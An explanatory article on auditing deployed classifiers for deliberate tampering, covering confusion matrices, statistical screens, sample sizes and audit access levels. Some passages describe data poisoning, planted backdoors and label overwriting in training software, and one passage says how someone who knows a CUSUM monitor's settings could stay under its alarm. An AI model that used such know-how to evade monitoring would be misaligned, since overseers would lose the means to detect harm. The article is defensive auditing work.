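# Detecting deliberate manipulation of deployed classifiers through class-level performance gaps

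## What is tampering with a classifier, and why compare performance class by class?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter sorts mail into "spam" and "not spam", and traffic-camera software sorts vehicles into cars, buses and bicycles. A deployed classifier is one in real use, and its operator is the organisation that runs it. An input's class is the category it truly belongs to. Most classifiers learn from examples. People collect inputs and label them, and a training procedure then adjusts the classifier's numerical parameters, called weights, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

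Tampering is a deliberate change to a classifier's data, weights, rules or reported answers, meant to alter its results for chosen inputs. Every classifier makes mistakes even without tampering, and many are ordinary errors caused by too little data, bad labels, bugs or changes in the world since training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its term "integrity violation" covers deliberate interference that makes a system misperform in a way that suits the attacker, but not design flaws that cause inaccuracy without an adversary. Users soon notice a classifier that fails on everything, so someone who wants a change to last has good reason to leave most inputs alone. An auditor, the person or body that tests the classifier, therefore has to check each category separately.

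### Reading a confusion matrix

In a hypothetical example, a mail filter sorts messages into three classes: ordinary mail, spam, and phishing, which is mail that impersonates a trusted sender to steal passwords or money. An auditor runs the filter on an audit set of 10,000 messages whose true classes the auditor knows, and counts the results in a table called a confusion matrix. Each row represents a true class, and each column represents a label the filter assigned.

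| True class | Labelled ordinary | Labelled spam | Labelled phishing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7,500 | 170 | 30 | 7,700 |
| Spam | 160 | 1,800 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Phishing | 20 | 10 | 270 | 300 |

Overall accuracy is the share of all messages on the diagonal, where the label matches the true class. Here it is 9,570 of 10,000, or 95.7%. Recall is the share of a class's true members that the classifier labels correctly, so it is calculated from a single row. For phishing, it is 270 of 300, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of inputs outside a class that the classifier puts in it. Of the 8,000 messages that are not spam, the filter put 180 in the spam folder, a rate of 2.25%. Low recall on phishing harms the people who receive the scams, and a high false positive rate for spam harms people who miss mail they wanted.

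A class-level gap is a difference in recall or error rate between one class or group and a stated comparison. The size of the gap depends on the comparison. In the table, phishing recall is about seven points below recall on ordinary mail but equal to recall on spam. An auditor might care more about how it compares with phishing recall in last month's version of the same filter.

### Why overall accuracy hides the damage

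Suppose someone alters the filter so that it catches 30 phishing messages instead of 270. Of the rest, 250 land among ordinary mail and 20 in the spam folder. The other two rows stay the same. Phishing recall falls from 90% to 10%, but the filter still labels 9,330 messages correctly, so overall accuracy falls by 2.4 points, from 95.7% to 93.3%.

The reason is that accuracy is an average of the recalls, weighted by class size. Write *s* for a class's share of the audit set and *r* for its recall:

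accuracy = *s*₁*r*₁ + *s*₂*r*₂ + … + *s*ₖ*r*ₖ

If the recall of only one class changes, every other term cancels when the auditor subtracts the new accuracy from the old:

fall in accuracy = *s* × (*r* before − *r* after)

A drop in one class's recall cannot lower accuracy by more than *s*, the class's share of the data, because recall cannot fall by more than 100 points. Phishing makes up 3% of the audit set, so a fall in phishing recall from 90% to 10% lowers accuracy by 0.03 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.024, or 2.4 points. Even if the filter missed every phishing message, accuracy would fall by only 2.7 points, because the filter was already missing a tenth of them.

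Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, states this bound alongside an experiment in which trucks were relabelled as cars, and points out that the rarest classes, which may matter most for safety, are the easiest to damage without detection. Dahme writes the bound in terms of the class's share of the training data, but the auditor measures accuracy on the audit set, so the class's share of that set is the one to use when the two differ. An auditor who tested equal numbers of all three kinds of mail would see overall accuracy fall by almost 27 points from the same damage. The bound also assumes that the other classes keep their recall, and an attack that lowers it will reduce overall accuracy further.

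An operator may or may not notice a 2.4-point change in accuracy, depending on how much accuracy normally varies between training runs. The change is much clearer in the confusion matrix, where the number of phishing messages classified correctly has fallen sharply. The false positive rate for ordinary mail has also risen from 7.8% (180 of 2,300) to 17.8% (410 of 2,300), so the auditor can see that most of the missed phishing messages were classified as ordinary.

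### Classes, groups and the demographic parity gap

Tampering can also target a group, which is a set of inputs that share some attribute other than their class, such as the sender's party or a person's sex. The class is what the classifier predicts, and a group usually includes inputs from more than one class. For example, mail from one party's campaigns includes both messages that people asked for and messages that they didn't. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) designed attacks on groups and judged them by two measures. Target damage is the loss of performance on the chosen group, and collateral damage is the loss on all other inputs, which the attacker tries to keep near zero.

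They define a group loosely, as a set of inputs that lie close together by some measure of distance. Such a group may have no name and no column in the data that identifies it, which makes auditing harder. A target can also combine a class with an attribute. *(A)iSpy* (2026), a paper on malicious code in machine-learning software, gives the example of green cars that a model labels as birds while accuracy on all other inputs stays high enough to pass standard validation checks. The earlier arithmetic still applies, with the group's share of the data in place of the class's.

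An auditor can calculate recall and false positive rates for each group and compare them. A cruder measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in how often they receive the positive label, regardless of the true labels. New York City uses something close to it in Local Law 144, the case study in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024). The law requires bias audits of hiring software to report selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but auditors don't have to establish which applicants would have done the job well.

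That makes the measure easy to compute but also easy to misread. If 30% of one party's mail is spam and 10% of the other's is, a spam filter that never errs will show a demographic parity gap of 20 points but no gap in error rates.

### Where tampering can happen, and who can do it

Tampering with a classifier through its training data is called poisoning, and an outsider can sometimes do it. Jagielski and colleagues consider an attacker who cannot see the model's weights or training set and can only plant bad examples where developers will later collect them. Attackers can also corrupt public labels. In *Poisoning the Genome* (2026), flipping labels for one region of a gene mostly harmed predictions for that region. Dahme lists targets closer to the operator, including the annotation files, the files that split data into training and test sets, and the code that prepares the inputs. A compromised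 labelling vendor, a supplier or an insider could tamper with these. The attack in *(A)iSpy* targets the training software and can overwrite labels inside the training engine, so someone inspecting the stored dataset might find nothing wrong.

A supplier can alter a model's weights before delivery, and anyone with write access to the finished model can change them afterwards. Either could plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a chosen trigger. Decision thresholds are simpler to change. Many classifiers compute a score for each class, and the operator picks the score at which a label applies. Raising the phishing threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 would cut recall without changing the weights, and might only require editing one number in a configuration file.

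Operators also add rules around their models, such as blocklists and exemptions. *Gmail is making it harder to ignore political fundraising emails* (Horne, 2026) describes an exemption that Google announced openly. From September 8, 2026, qualifying US political committees could avoid Gmail's usual spam filtering if they met verification and security requirements and kept their spam rate below 0.3%. Such a rule fits the definition of tampering because it is a deliberate change meant to alter results for chosen senders, although the word sounds odd for a published policy. The resulting gap would be deliberate, but an auditor who measured it would be wrong to infer that anyone had hidden it.

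The last place is the answers given to an auditor, which an operator can falsify while the classifier itself goes on as before.

Outsiders mostly have access to data and supplied components, while insiders have whatever access their jobs allow. The operator controls nearly everything, including the thresholds, the rules and the auditor's access. Tampering does not include the well-known kind of attack that NIST calls evasion, in which the attacker disguises an input, for example by doctoring a road sign, and leaves the classifier unchanged.

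### Two separate questions

An auditor who suspects tampering has to ask whether the gap is real, and then whether someone caused it on purpose. People often conflate these questions. In *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*, Ferguson (2025), chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, told the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, that according to recent reporting, Gmail's spam filters routinely blocked messages from Republican senders but let through similar messages from Democrats. That is a claim about a gap between groups. He also wrote that the reporting suggested Gmail's administration was "designed to have partisan effects", which is a claim about intent, citing political preferences that company employees had expressed in the past.

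Professional spam trackers told Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, that mail from WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, hits spamtraps far more often than mail from its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. Spamtraps are addresses set up to catch unsolicited mail, and hitting them damages a sender's reputation with filters everywhere. The head of one widely used blocklist attributed the difference to how the mail is sent, not to its political content. If that is correct, Gmail could block one party's mail more often without anyone at Google intending it.

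Neither account shows whether Gmail's error rates differed between the parties. Ferguson's letter contains no error rates, and counts of spamtrap hits describe the senders, not Gmail's mistakes. Measuring the gap would require the false positive rate for each party, which is the share of messages recipients had asked for that Gmail filed as spam. A large difference between those rates would establish a gap in errors but not its cause.

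### What the auditor can see

How well an auditor can answer either question depends on what they can access. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels, which amount to access to outputs, internals and records.

Black-box access is the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, and nothing else. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) says outside researchers often have only this access, whereas a company's own teams may see everything. With a labelled audit set, black-box access is enough to fill in a confusion matrix, which can provide much of the evidence for whether a gap is real. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit because the evidence comes from the deployed model. The same training data or procedure can produce many different models, so studying only the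 data or procedure does not reveal how the deployed model behaves.

They also concede that black-box audits cannot reveal developers' intentions. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add that an auditor who sees only outputs cannot study a system's parts separately, and so cannot distinguish a separate filter from the model behind it. In the phishing example, an edited weight, a raised threshold or a new blocklist entry could each produce the same collapsed row.

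An auditor with access to internals can inspect the model's weights and intermediate computations, and its thresholds if the operator includes them. The auditor can then compare the weights with a known good copy or check for backdoors. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) treats such techniques as indicators, not as automatic proof of a cause. For example, the auditor may see that a threshold has changed but cannot tell from the number alone who changed it or why.

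The auditor needs records for that, including the training data and labelling history, source code, documentation and internal test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also lists system logs, process documents and checkpoint histories (saved copies of a model from successive stages of its development). Casper and colleagues note that training data helps an auditor investigate poisoning, and that details of training can help trace a risk to an intentional choice. In the phishing example, the auditor might learn from a log which account changed the threshold and when, and from a process document whether anyone had approved the change.

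Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented incident to show how much an investigator's access matters. An AI assistant at a financial firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider, which holds the weights and training data, traces the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm has only its logs and configuration and reaches medium confidence. A regulator with only the outputs can show that the harm is systematic but cannot isolate the cause. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also include harmful behaviour without an attack among the possible causes, as the null hypothesis, so that investigators need not assume every incident is hostile.

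The developer usually holds the evidence that best explains a failure, and the person who first notices the harm usually can't get it. This is harder still when the operator is itself under suspicion. A provider can also update or retire a model without notice, so an outside auditor may be unable to repeat a test. An auditor who finds a gap should therefore save the inputs, outputs, dates and any version number immediately.

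## How does a statistical screen decide that a gap is real?

A classifier's measured recall varies from one sample of inputs to the next, even when nobody has changed the classifier. A screen, which is a statistical procedure that flags class-level gaps for investigation, therefore has to pick out the gaps that chance is unlikely to produce.

Suppose the operator of a mail filter installs an update. In a test before the update, the filter caught 180 of 200 phishing messages, a recall of 90%. Afterwards, it caught 156 of a fresh sample of 200, or 78%. An auditor wants to know whether recall really fell.

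### Choosing the metric and the comparison

The auditor should choose the metric before seeing any results, because computing five metrics and reporting the worst amounts to running five tests. The right metric depends on whom each kind of error harms. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) describe an audit pipeline for clinical risk models that starts from the decision each score informs. For sepsis alerts, they give priority to missed cases, because survival falls with each hour that treatment is late. For a hospital mortality score, they give priority to calibration, because doctors read the score as a probability. If the score is calibrated, about 20% of patients with a 20% score die. For phishing, the main harm comes from missed messages, so the auditor picks recall.

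The auditor must next choose what to compare phishing recall with. Other classes are the easiest comparison, since one round of testing covers them all, but classes differ in difficulty. Scammers write phishing to resemble ordinary mail, so a filter that nobody has tampered with may still catch a smaller share of it than of other classes. Comparing the filter's phishing recall with its recall in an earlier test largely removes that problem, provided the auditor draws both samples in the same way. However, this comparison reveals only changes since the earlier test, so it can miss a weakness planted before then. Comparison with a reference model, trained by the documented honest procedure, can expose a weakness that was there from the start, but the auditor needs enough access to build this model.

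### Estimating the gap

The estimated gap is 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12, or 12 points. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, is

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 200 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 200) ≈ 0.036

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so here it runs from about 4.9 to 19.1 points. If the auditor repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap.

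The interval excludes zero, so recall probably fell. The size of the drop is much less certain, which matters if the auditor has decided in advance to ignore drops of less than five points. The estimated drop is only 1.9 standard errors above that tolerance, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.03. The evidence that the drop exceeds five points is therefore weaker than the strong evidence that recall fell at all.

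### Three ways to test it

A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no true gap. It is not the probability that the filter is working properly, and it does not indicate whether anyone acted deliberately.

The two-proportion test is the usual choice for large samples. The auditor assumes that the update made no difference and pools the two samples, which gives a recall of 336 of 400, or 84%. The gap is then divided by the standard error that this pooled recall implies:

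z = 0.12 / √(0.84 × 0.16 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 3.3

A z of 3.3 corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.001. The calculation uses a bell-curve approximation that works well when, as a common rule of thumb, each sample contains at least five hits and five misses.

Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. The filter missed 64 of the 400 messages. The auditor works out every way those 64 misses could have fallen between the two samples, then adds up the probabilities of the splits at least as lopsided as the observed 44 and 20. The resulting p-value is about 0.0016, so the two tests agree for practical purposes. They can disagree when a class is rare. If recall had fallen from 18 of 20 to 12 of 20, the two-proportion test would give a p-value of about 0.03 and Fisher's test about 0.065, so an auditor working at the 5% level would flag the class under the first test but not the second.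 Fisher's test is the safer choice there, although it tends to be cautious and will miss some real gaps.

In a permutation test, the auditor shuffles the labels "before" and "after" among the 400 messages, recalculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. For a comparison of two recalls, this only approximates Fisher's test, so there is little reason to use it. The permutation test is more useful for measures with no convenient formula, such as the largest gap between any two of 14 groups. The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. With 5,000 shuffles, the minimum is about 0.0002, which is too large for an auditor who needs 0.00005.

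All these calculations assume that the messages are independent. Phishing often arrives in campaigns of near-identical mail, so 200 messages from 20 campaigns contain much less information than 200 unrelated ones. To account for this, the auditor can keep one message per campaign or shuffle each campaign as a unit.

They also assume two separate samples. If the auditor ran the same 200 messages through both versions of the filter, McNemar's test is a better choice. It uses only the messages whose result changed. Suppose the new version missed 30 messages that the old one caught, and caught 6 that the old one missed. Recall still falls from 180 to 156 of the 200 messages, but if nothing had really changed, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 6 would be only about 0.00007. An auditor who saves the old inputs can therefore use a much more sensitive test without collecting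 more messages.

### Correcting for the number of classes

An auditor who tests 100 unchanged classes at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%.

If the filter has 10 classes, the threshold is 0.005, and the screen flags phishing, which has a p-value of 0.001. If the filter has 100 classes, the threshold is 0.0005, and the screen does not flag it. The evidence about phishing is the same in both cases, but with 100 classes the auditor had more chances to find a gap that looked as bad.

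Benjamini-Hochberg is a less strict method that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. The auditor ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, and the one at rank *k* passes if it is at most 0.05 × *k*/*m*. The screen flags every class up to the last rank that passes. This table shows a hypothetical result for the five smallest p-values among 100 classes, where none of the other 95 passes.

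| Rank | Class | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fake invoices | 0.00004 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | Lottery scams | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | Phishing | 0.0011 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | Newsletters | 0.0032 | 0.0005 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | Receipts | 0.0040 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |

Bonferroni flags the first two classes. Benjamini-Hochberg also flags phishing, but only because two other classes have even smaller p-values. If phishing were the only class with a small p-value, it would be at rank 1, where the threshold is 0.0005, the same as under Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg therefore helps most when many classes have changed, as they might after a botched update, and has no advantage over Bonferroni when someone has damaged a single class.

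A complaint that named phishing before the test would justify testing that class alone, without correcting for multiple comparisons. If the suspicion came from the screen itself, the auditor can draw a new sample of phishing messages and run one more test on that sample.

### Certifying or flagging many overlapping groups

Groups are harder to screen than classes because they overlap. A woman of 50 belongs to the groups "women", "over 45" and "women over 45", so an error in her case affects all three. The Bonferroni correction remains valid for overlapping groups, but it makes the threshold stricter for each added group as if that group were an entirely new chance of error, and it cannot handle an infinite collection of groups.

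Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap instead. Their audit needs only the model's predictions on labelled data held out from training, so black-box access is enough. They define a group's disparity as its average score on some metric minus a target, such as the average for everyone. To certify groups, meaning to guarantee that performance is no worse than a stated bound, the auditor takes these steps:

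1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the audit set, with replacement, so that some inputs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Recalculate the disparity of every group in this sample, and record the largest deviation from the original estimates after rescaling for group size.
3. Repeat many times and take the 95th percentile of those largest deviations.
4. Use that one number to set a margin of error for every group.

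The bounds hold for all the groups at once because the margin comes from the worst deviation in each resample. Overlapping groups need no separate correction, since each resample recalculates every group from the same people. Estimates for tiny groups vary so much that, without the rescaling in step 2, they would force a huge margin on every group. With the rescaling, a group's margin is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its size, as in an ordinary confidence interval. Below a minimum share of the data, which Cherian and Candès set at 1% in their example, the margin widens much faster as groups get smaller.

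One demonstration of certification used a model that outputs a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The test covered 1,275 overlapping intervals of the input, using 4,000 synthetic data points. It showed with 95% confidence that the range contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1, and at least 83.0% of the time in every interval of length 2.

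Flagging groups works with a looser guarantee, because Cherian and Candès reason that a false flag does less harm than a false certificate of fairness. They apply it to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people and 58 groups formed from race, gender and age. They flag a group if its false positive rate exceeds the average by more than five percentage points, and they hold the false discovery rate at 10%, so on average up to one flag in ten may be false. That is sensible when a flag only starts an investigation, but an auditor who intends to publish the list, or to accuse someone based on it, should want a stricter standard. The guarantees are also approximations that hold in large samples.

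### What happened when KAISEN tested its own audit

KAISEN combines several of these steps, and Roy and colleagues tested each one until it failed. They generated synthetic records of 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases, trained models to predict the disease, and compared groups along 15 attributes such as income, insurance and race. They built disparities into the data, so they knew the right answers. Because the records are synthetic, the results describe how the audit behaves and are not evidence of how real hospitals treat patients.

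Their main measure is the equalized odds difference. For two groups, it is the larger of the gap in recall and the gap in false positive rate. For an attribute with several groups, they take the largest value across all pairs. They test it with a conditional permutation test, which shuffles group labels only among patients with the same true outcome and from the same simulated cohort, so each group keeps its original numbers of sick and healthy patients. Unrestricted shuffling would also change how common the disease is in each group, which is separate from how often the model errs. They run 5,000 shuffles per test and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction across the combinations of disease and attribute.

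The size of a gap poorly predicted whether the test flagged it. Race had an average gap of 27 points but reached significance in only 11 of the 16 diseases, while food security had a gap of 18.5 points and reached significance in all 16. This happened because race was split five ways, which left only about nine sick patients in the smallest group. When Roy and colleagues divided each gap by the smallest gap the data could reliably detect, the rank correlation with the number of significant results rose from 0.56 to 0.78. The age gap of 11 points was never significant, but the data could not have reliably detected an age gap below 33 points, so the result does not show that the model performs equally well across age groups.

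KAISEN also includes a diagnostic meant to determine whether a flagged gap arose because the model relied on misleading inputs or because one group had worse labels. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. But when Roy and colleagues gave it the wrong list of suspect inputs, it identified none of the 48 cases in which the model had relied on misleading inputs, and it gave no sign of the failure. Neither explanation involves intent, so even a correct diagnosis would not show whether anyone had tampered with the model.

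### Ratio thresholds and the four-fifths rule

Some screens use a fixed ratio instead of a significance test. The best known is the four-fifths rule, from US federal guidelines on hiring. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) says enforcement agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest rate for any group.

A ratio does not reflect sample size. If an employer hires 4 of 10 women and 6 of 10 men, the ratio is 0.67 and the rule raises a flag, although Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.66. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) reports simulations in which the rule often produced false alarms when the underlying groups did not differ. The rule can also miss a real gap. In the phishing example, recall after the update is 87% of its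 earlier level, which would pass a four-fifths test even if the auditor had a million messages showing the same drop. The result also depends on whether the auditor counts the phishing that the filter catches or the phishing that it misses. The share caught fell by about an eighth, but the share missed more than doubled, from 10% to 22%.

The EEOC guidelines say that smaller differences can count if they are both statistically and practically significant, and that larger ones may not count if they come from small numbers and are not statistically significant. Raghavan and Kim (2026) write that significance tests fix some of the four-fifths rule's deficiencies but share other limitations with it. They also point out that courts use such tests to review a practice after someone has challenged it, whereas developers use them as a target while building a model. If an operator has tuned a classifier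 to pass a particular test, the auditor learns less from a pass.

The rule's legal standing changed in 2026. In June, the Justice Department opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that the guidelines were unconstitutional because they allowed liability for unequal effects "without regard to an employer's likely intent". Under the opinion, a statistical disparity should serve only as evidence of intentional discrimination. *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, stressed that the opinion lacked the force of law and that employers could still face disparate-impact claims.

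The EEOC then voted 2-1 on December 8 to rescind its employee selection guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) also reports that the commission approved a final rule. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still provides for disparate impact liability. Before the vote, the National Law Review reported that the commission's agenda projected an effective date in January 2027 and that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. An auditor can still calculate the ratio but should no longer present it as the EEOC's standard for adverse impact.

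### Watching a live system

Auditors often test a live system repeatedly, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. An auditor who stops at the first significant result will eventually find one in almost any system. With an independent test every week at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Adding new messages to a growing sample and retesting the total raises the false alarm rate less, because the successive samples overlap, but ten evenly spaced tests still raise it from 5% to about 19%.

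CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a common way to control this. The auditor keeps a running total of how far each new measurement exceeds its normal level, subtracts a small allowance each time, and never lets the total fall below zero:

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + (*S*ₜ − μ₀) − κ)

*S*ₜ is the latest measurement, μ₀ is its normal average and κ is the allowance. An alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold *h*. Suppose the auditor tests 200 phishing messages a week, the normal miss rate is 10%, κ is 0.03 and *h* is 0.15. If the miss rate jumps to 22%, the total grows by about 0.09 a week and the alarm sounds in the second week. If it rises only to 15%, the total grows by about 0.02 a week and the alarm takes about eight weeks, but a single week's test would probably miss a change that small. A rise of two percentage points is less than the allowance, so someone who knew the settings could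 cause a rise that size with little risk of an alarm.

CUSUM still raises false alarms, so auditors set *h* to make the average run length, the expected time between false alarms when nothing has changed, acceptably long. KAISEN's results suggest that this threshold is hard to set. Roy and colleagues tracked the gap between patients with commercial insurance and those with public or no insurance, in windows of 1,200 patients, and estimated the normal level from the first eight windows. From window 20, they suppressed correct detections in the disadvantaged group. At their reference threshold, the 27 false alarms and seven of the eight missed changes came from different simulated cohorts, while the disease made much less difference. They concluded that a threshold tuned on one cohort does not carry over to another.

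Testing by betting lets an auditor check the results after every message while keeping the chance of a false alarm below a fixed limit. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that the filter still misses 10% of phishing. Each missed phishing message multiplies the auditor's money by 2.2, and each caught one multiplies it by 0.867. If the claim is true, the bet is fair, because 0.10 × 2.2 + 0.90 × 0.867 = 1. Ville's inequality shows that a fair bet has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The auditor can therefore stop and raise an alarm on reaching $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period. If the true miss rate is 22%, reaching $20 takes about 50 phishing messages on average.

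The guarantee depends on the 10% being right. If that figure is an estimate from 200 earlier messages, the auditor should bet against a higher miss rate, such as 15%, to allow for the uncertainty. The stake also shrinks while the filter works normally. After 1,000 messages with no change in recall, it would typically be so small that if the miss rate then jumped to 22%, the auditor would need roughly 800 more messages to get back to $1. CUSUM avoids this delay by never letting its total fall below zero, but as a result it will eventually raise a false alarm.

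## What can a screen find when a class has few examples?

A screen can miss a real gap if the auditor has too few examples of the class. The number needed depends on the size of the gap and on how sure the auditor wants to be of finding it.

### How many examples the auditor needs

Power is the probability that a screen flags a gap of a given size when the gap exists. Auditors often aim for 80%, which still means missing one such gap in five. Write *p*₁ and *p*₂ for a class's recall before and after a change. The number of true members to test on each side is roughly

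*n* = (*z*ₐ + *z*ᵦ)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *z*ₐ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and *z*ᵦ is 0.84 for 80% power. For the mail filter whose phishing recall falls from 90% to 78%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1716) / 0.0144, or about 143 phishing messages in each of the two samples. A Bonferroni correction for 100 classes raises *z*ₐ to 3.48 and the number of messages needed in each sample to about 340.

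Those figures count only phishing messages. If phishing makes up 3% of mail, an auditor sampling at random has to label about 4,800 messages to find 143 phishing ones, and about 11,300 to find 340.

The formula divides by the square of the gap, so small gaps take many more examples to detect. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 680 examples on each side. Allowing for a tolerance also raises the number needed. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, subtract the tolerated gap from the expected one before squaring. An auditor who wants to show that the 12-point fall exceeds a five-point tolerance therefore needs about 420 examples on each side instead of 143.

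Auditors often have to work with whatever data exist. They can then solve the same formula for the smallest gap they can detect with that sample size. This table shows that minimum detectable gap for a class that starts at 90% recall, with 80% power.

| Examples on each side | Smallest detectable fall, one class tested | Smallest detectable fall, 100 classes tested |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36 points | 55 points |
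| 50 | 22 points | 36 points |
| 200 | 10 points | 16 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 7 points |

The first row is rough because 20 examples are too few for the bell-curve approximation, but an exact calculation leads to much the same conclusion. Suppose the filter caught 18 of 20 phishing messages before an update and 15 of 20 afterwards. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.4, and an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of 8 points to a fall of 38. If true recall had dropped from 90% to 75%, the test would flag the drop only about one time in seven.

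Roy and colleagues found that the average gap was smaller than the minimum detectable gap for 12 of the 15 attributes in their synthetic patient records. Their calculation is pessimistic because it assumes both groups are as small as the smallest one, and ten of those 12 attributes still reached significance in at least 11 of the 16 diseases. But it does identify cases where no gap could be detected. When they combined race with insurance, the smallest group had about three sick patients and the minimum detectable gap was 102 points, more than any possible gap.

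Some groups are too small for a test to detect a disadvantage, however badly a classifier treats them. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) derives the minimum group sizes for the demographic parity gap. If a classifier rejects 90% of people overall, even a group that is rejected entirely needs at least 35 members before the test can show that it fares worse, because rejection is already the normal result.

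An auditor needs fewer examples to detect a collapse in a class that the classifier usually gets right. If the filter's phishing recall has long been 90%, the chance that it misses four unrelated phishing messages in a row is 0.0001. Four examples could therefore reveal a total failure, even after a correction for 100 classes, but partial damage would usually go undetected in a sample that small.

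### Unequal group sizes

An auditor may have thousands of examples of one group and only a few of another. Adding examples of the large group soon stops helping, because the uncertainty in the recall gap comes almost entirely from the small group. If true recall is 78% in a group with 20 examples and 90% in a group with 200, the standard error of the gap is about 9.5 points. Increasing the larger sample to 20,000 lowers it only to 9.3 points.

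If the auditor can choose how many examples to collect from each group, Singh and colleagues recommend dividing them in proportion to each group's standard deviation on the chosen metric. The benefit over an equal split can be trivial. For recalls of 90% and 78%, the best split is 42% to 58%, which saves only about seven examples out of 286.

Sampling groups at their natural frequency can require far more people than sampling them in the best proportions. Singh and colleagues describe a model that predicts income from US census survey data, in which Black respondents make up 7% of the records. With the best split, detecting a nine-point demographic parity gap between Black and white respondents takes 855 people. By the same formula, a sample that is 7% Black and 93% white would need about 3,200.

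The number of people needed also depends on the metric. In the same example, the gap in recall was 11 points, but detecting it took 1,379 people, because only those who truly had high incomes counted towards recall. All these calculations require a guess at each group's performance before the audit begins, which Singh and colleagues suggest taking from earlier audits, the training data or a small pilot study.

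### Why the largest observed gap overstates the true one

Auditors who compare many groups often report the difference between the best and the worst. Suppose ten groups all have a true recall of 90%, and the auditor tests 50 examples of each. Each measured recall has a standard error of about 4.2 points. The measured recalls of any two groups will differ by about 5 points on average, but the highest and lowest of the ten will differ by about 13, because the auditor has picked the groups with the most extreme sampling errors.

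Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in all six summary measures they examined, including the best-to-worst difference, the best-to-worst ratio and the average deviation from the mean. They simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into 5 to 150 groups, with known true performance. The overstatement grew as the groups became more numerous and therefore smaller. An auditor could wrongly conclude that a classifier treats languages less equally than age bands simply because there are more languages.

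For the variance of performance across groups, they could write the bias down exactly:

expected observed variance = true variance + average of the groups' squared standard errors

The correction is to estimate the last term and subtract it, setting any negative result to zero. In the example with ten groups, the true variance is zero and the last term is 0.0018, so the correction removes the whole apparent difference on average.

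The corrected figure still needs a margin of error, and the ordinary bootstrap gives an unreliable one. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people, each group with a true performance of 80%. In 1,000 repetitions, the 95% bootstrap interval never contained the true variance, even when they applied the correction to every resample. The measured values vary randomly around the true ones, and the resampled values vary again around the measured ones. This roughly doubles the noise, but the correction subtracts only one round of it. Their "double-corrected" estimate subtracts both rounds, and its interval contained the true variance 99.7% of the time.

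The score of zero is harsh on the uncorrected method, because the true variance was exactly zero and an observed variance almost never is. But when true performance ranged from 10% to 90%, the method's intervals still contained the true value only 15.4% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the single correction and 94.9% for the double one.

The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained an income classifier on 1994 US census records, and the ordinary intervals indicated that its recall varied by race and by age. The double-corrected intervals included zero for both. Whether recall varied remains open because some groups were tiny, such as the oldest age band, which made up 0.1% of the test data.

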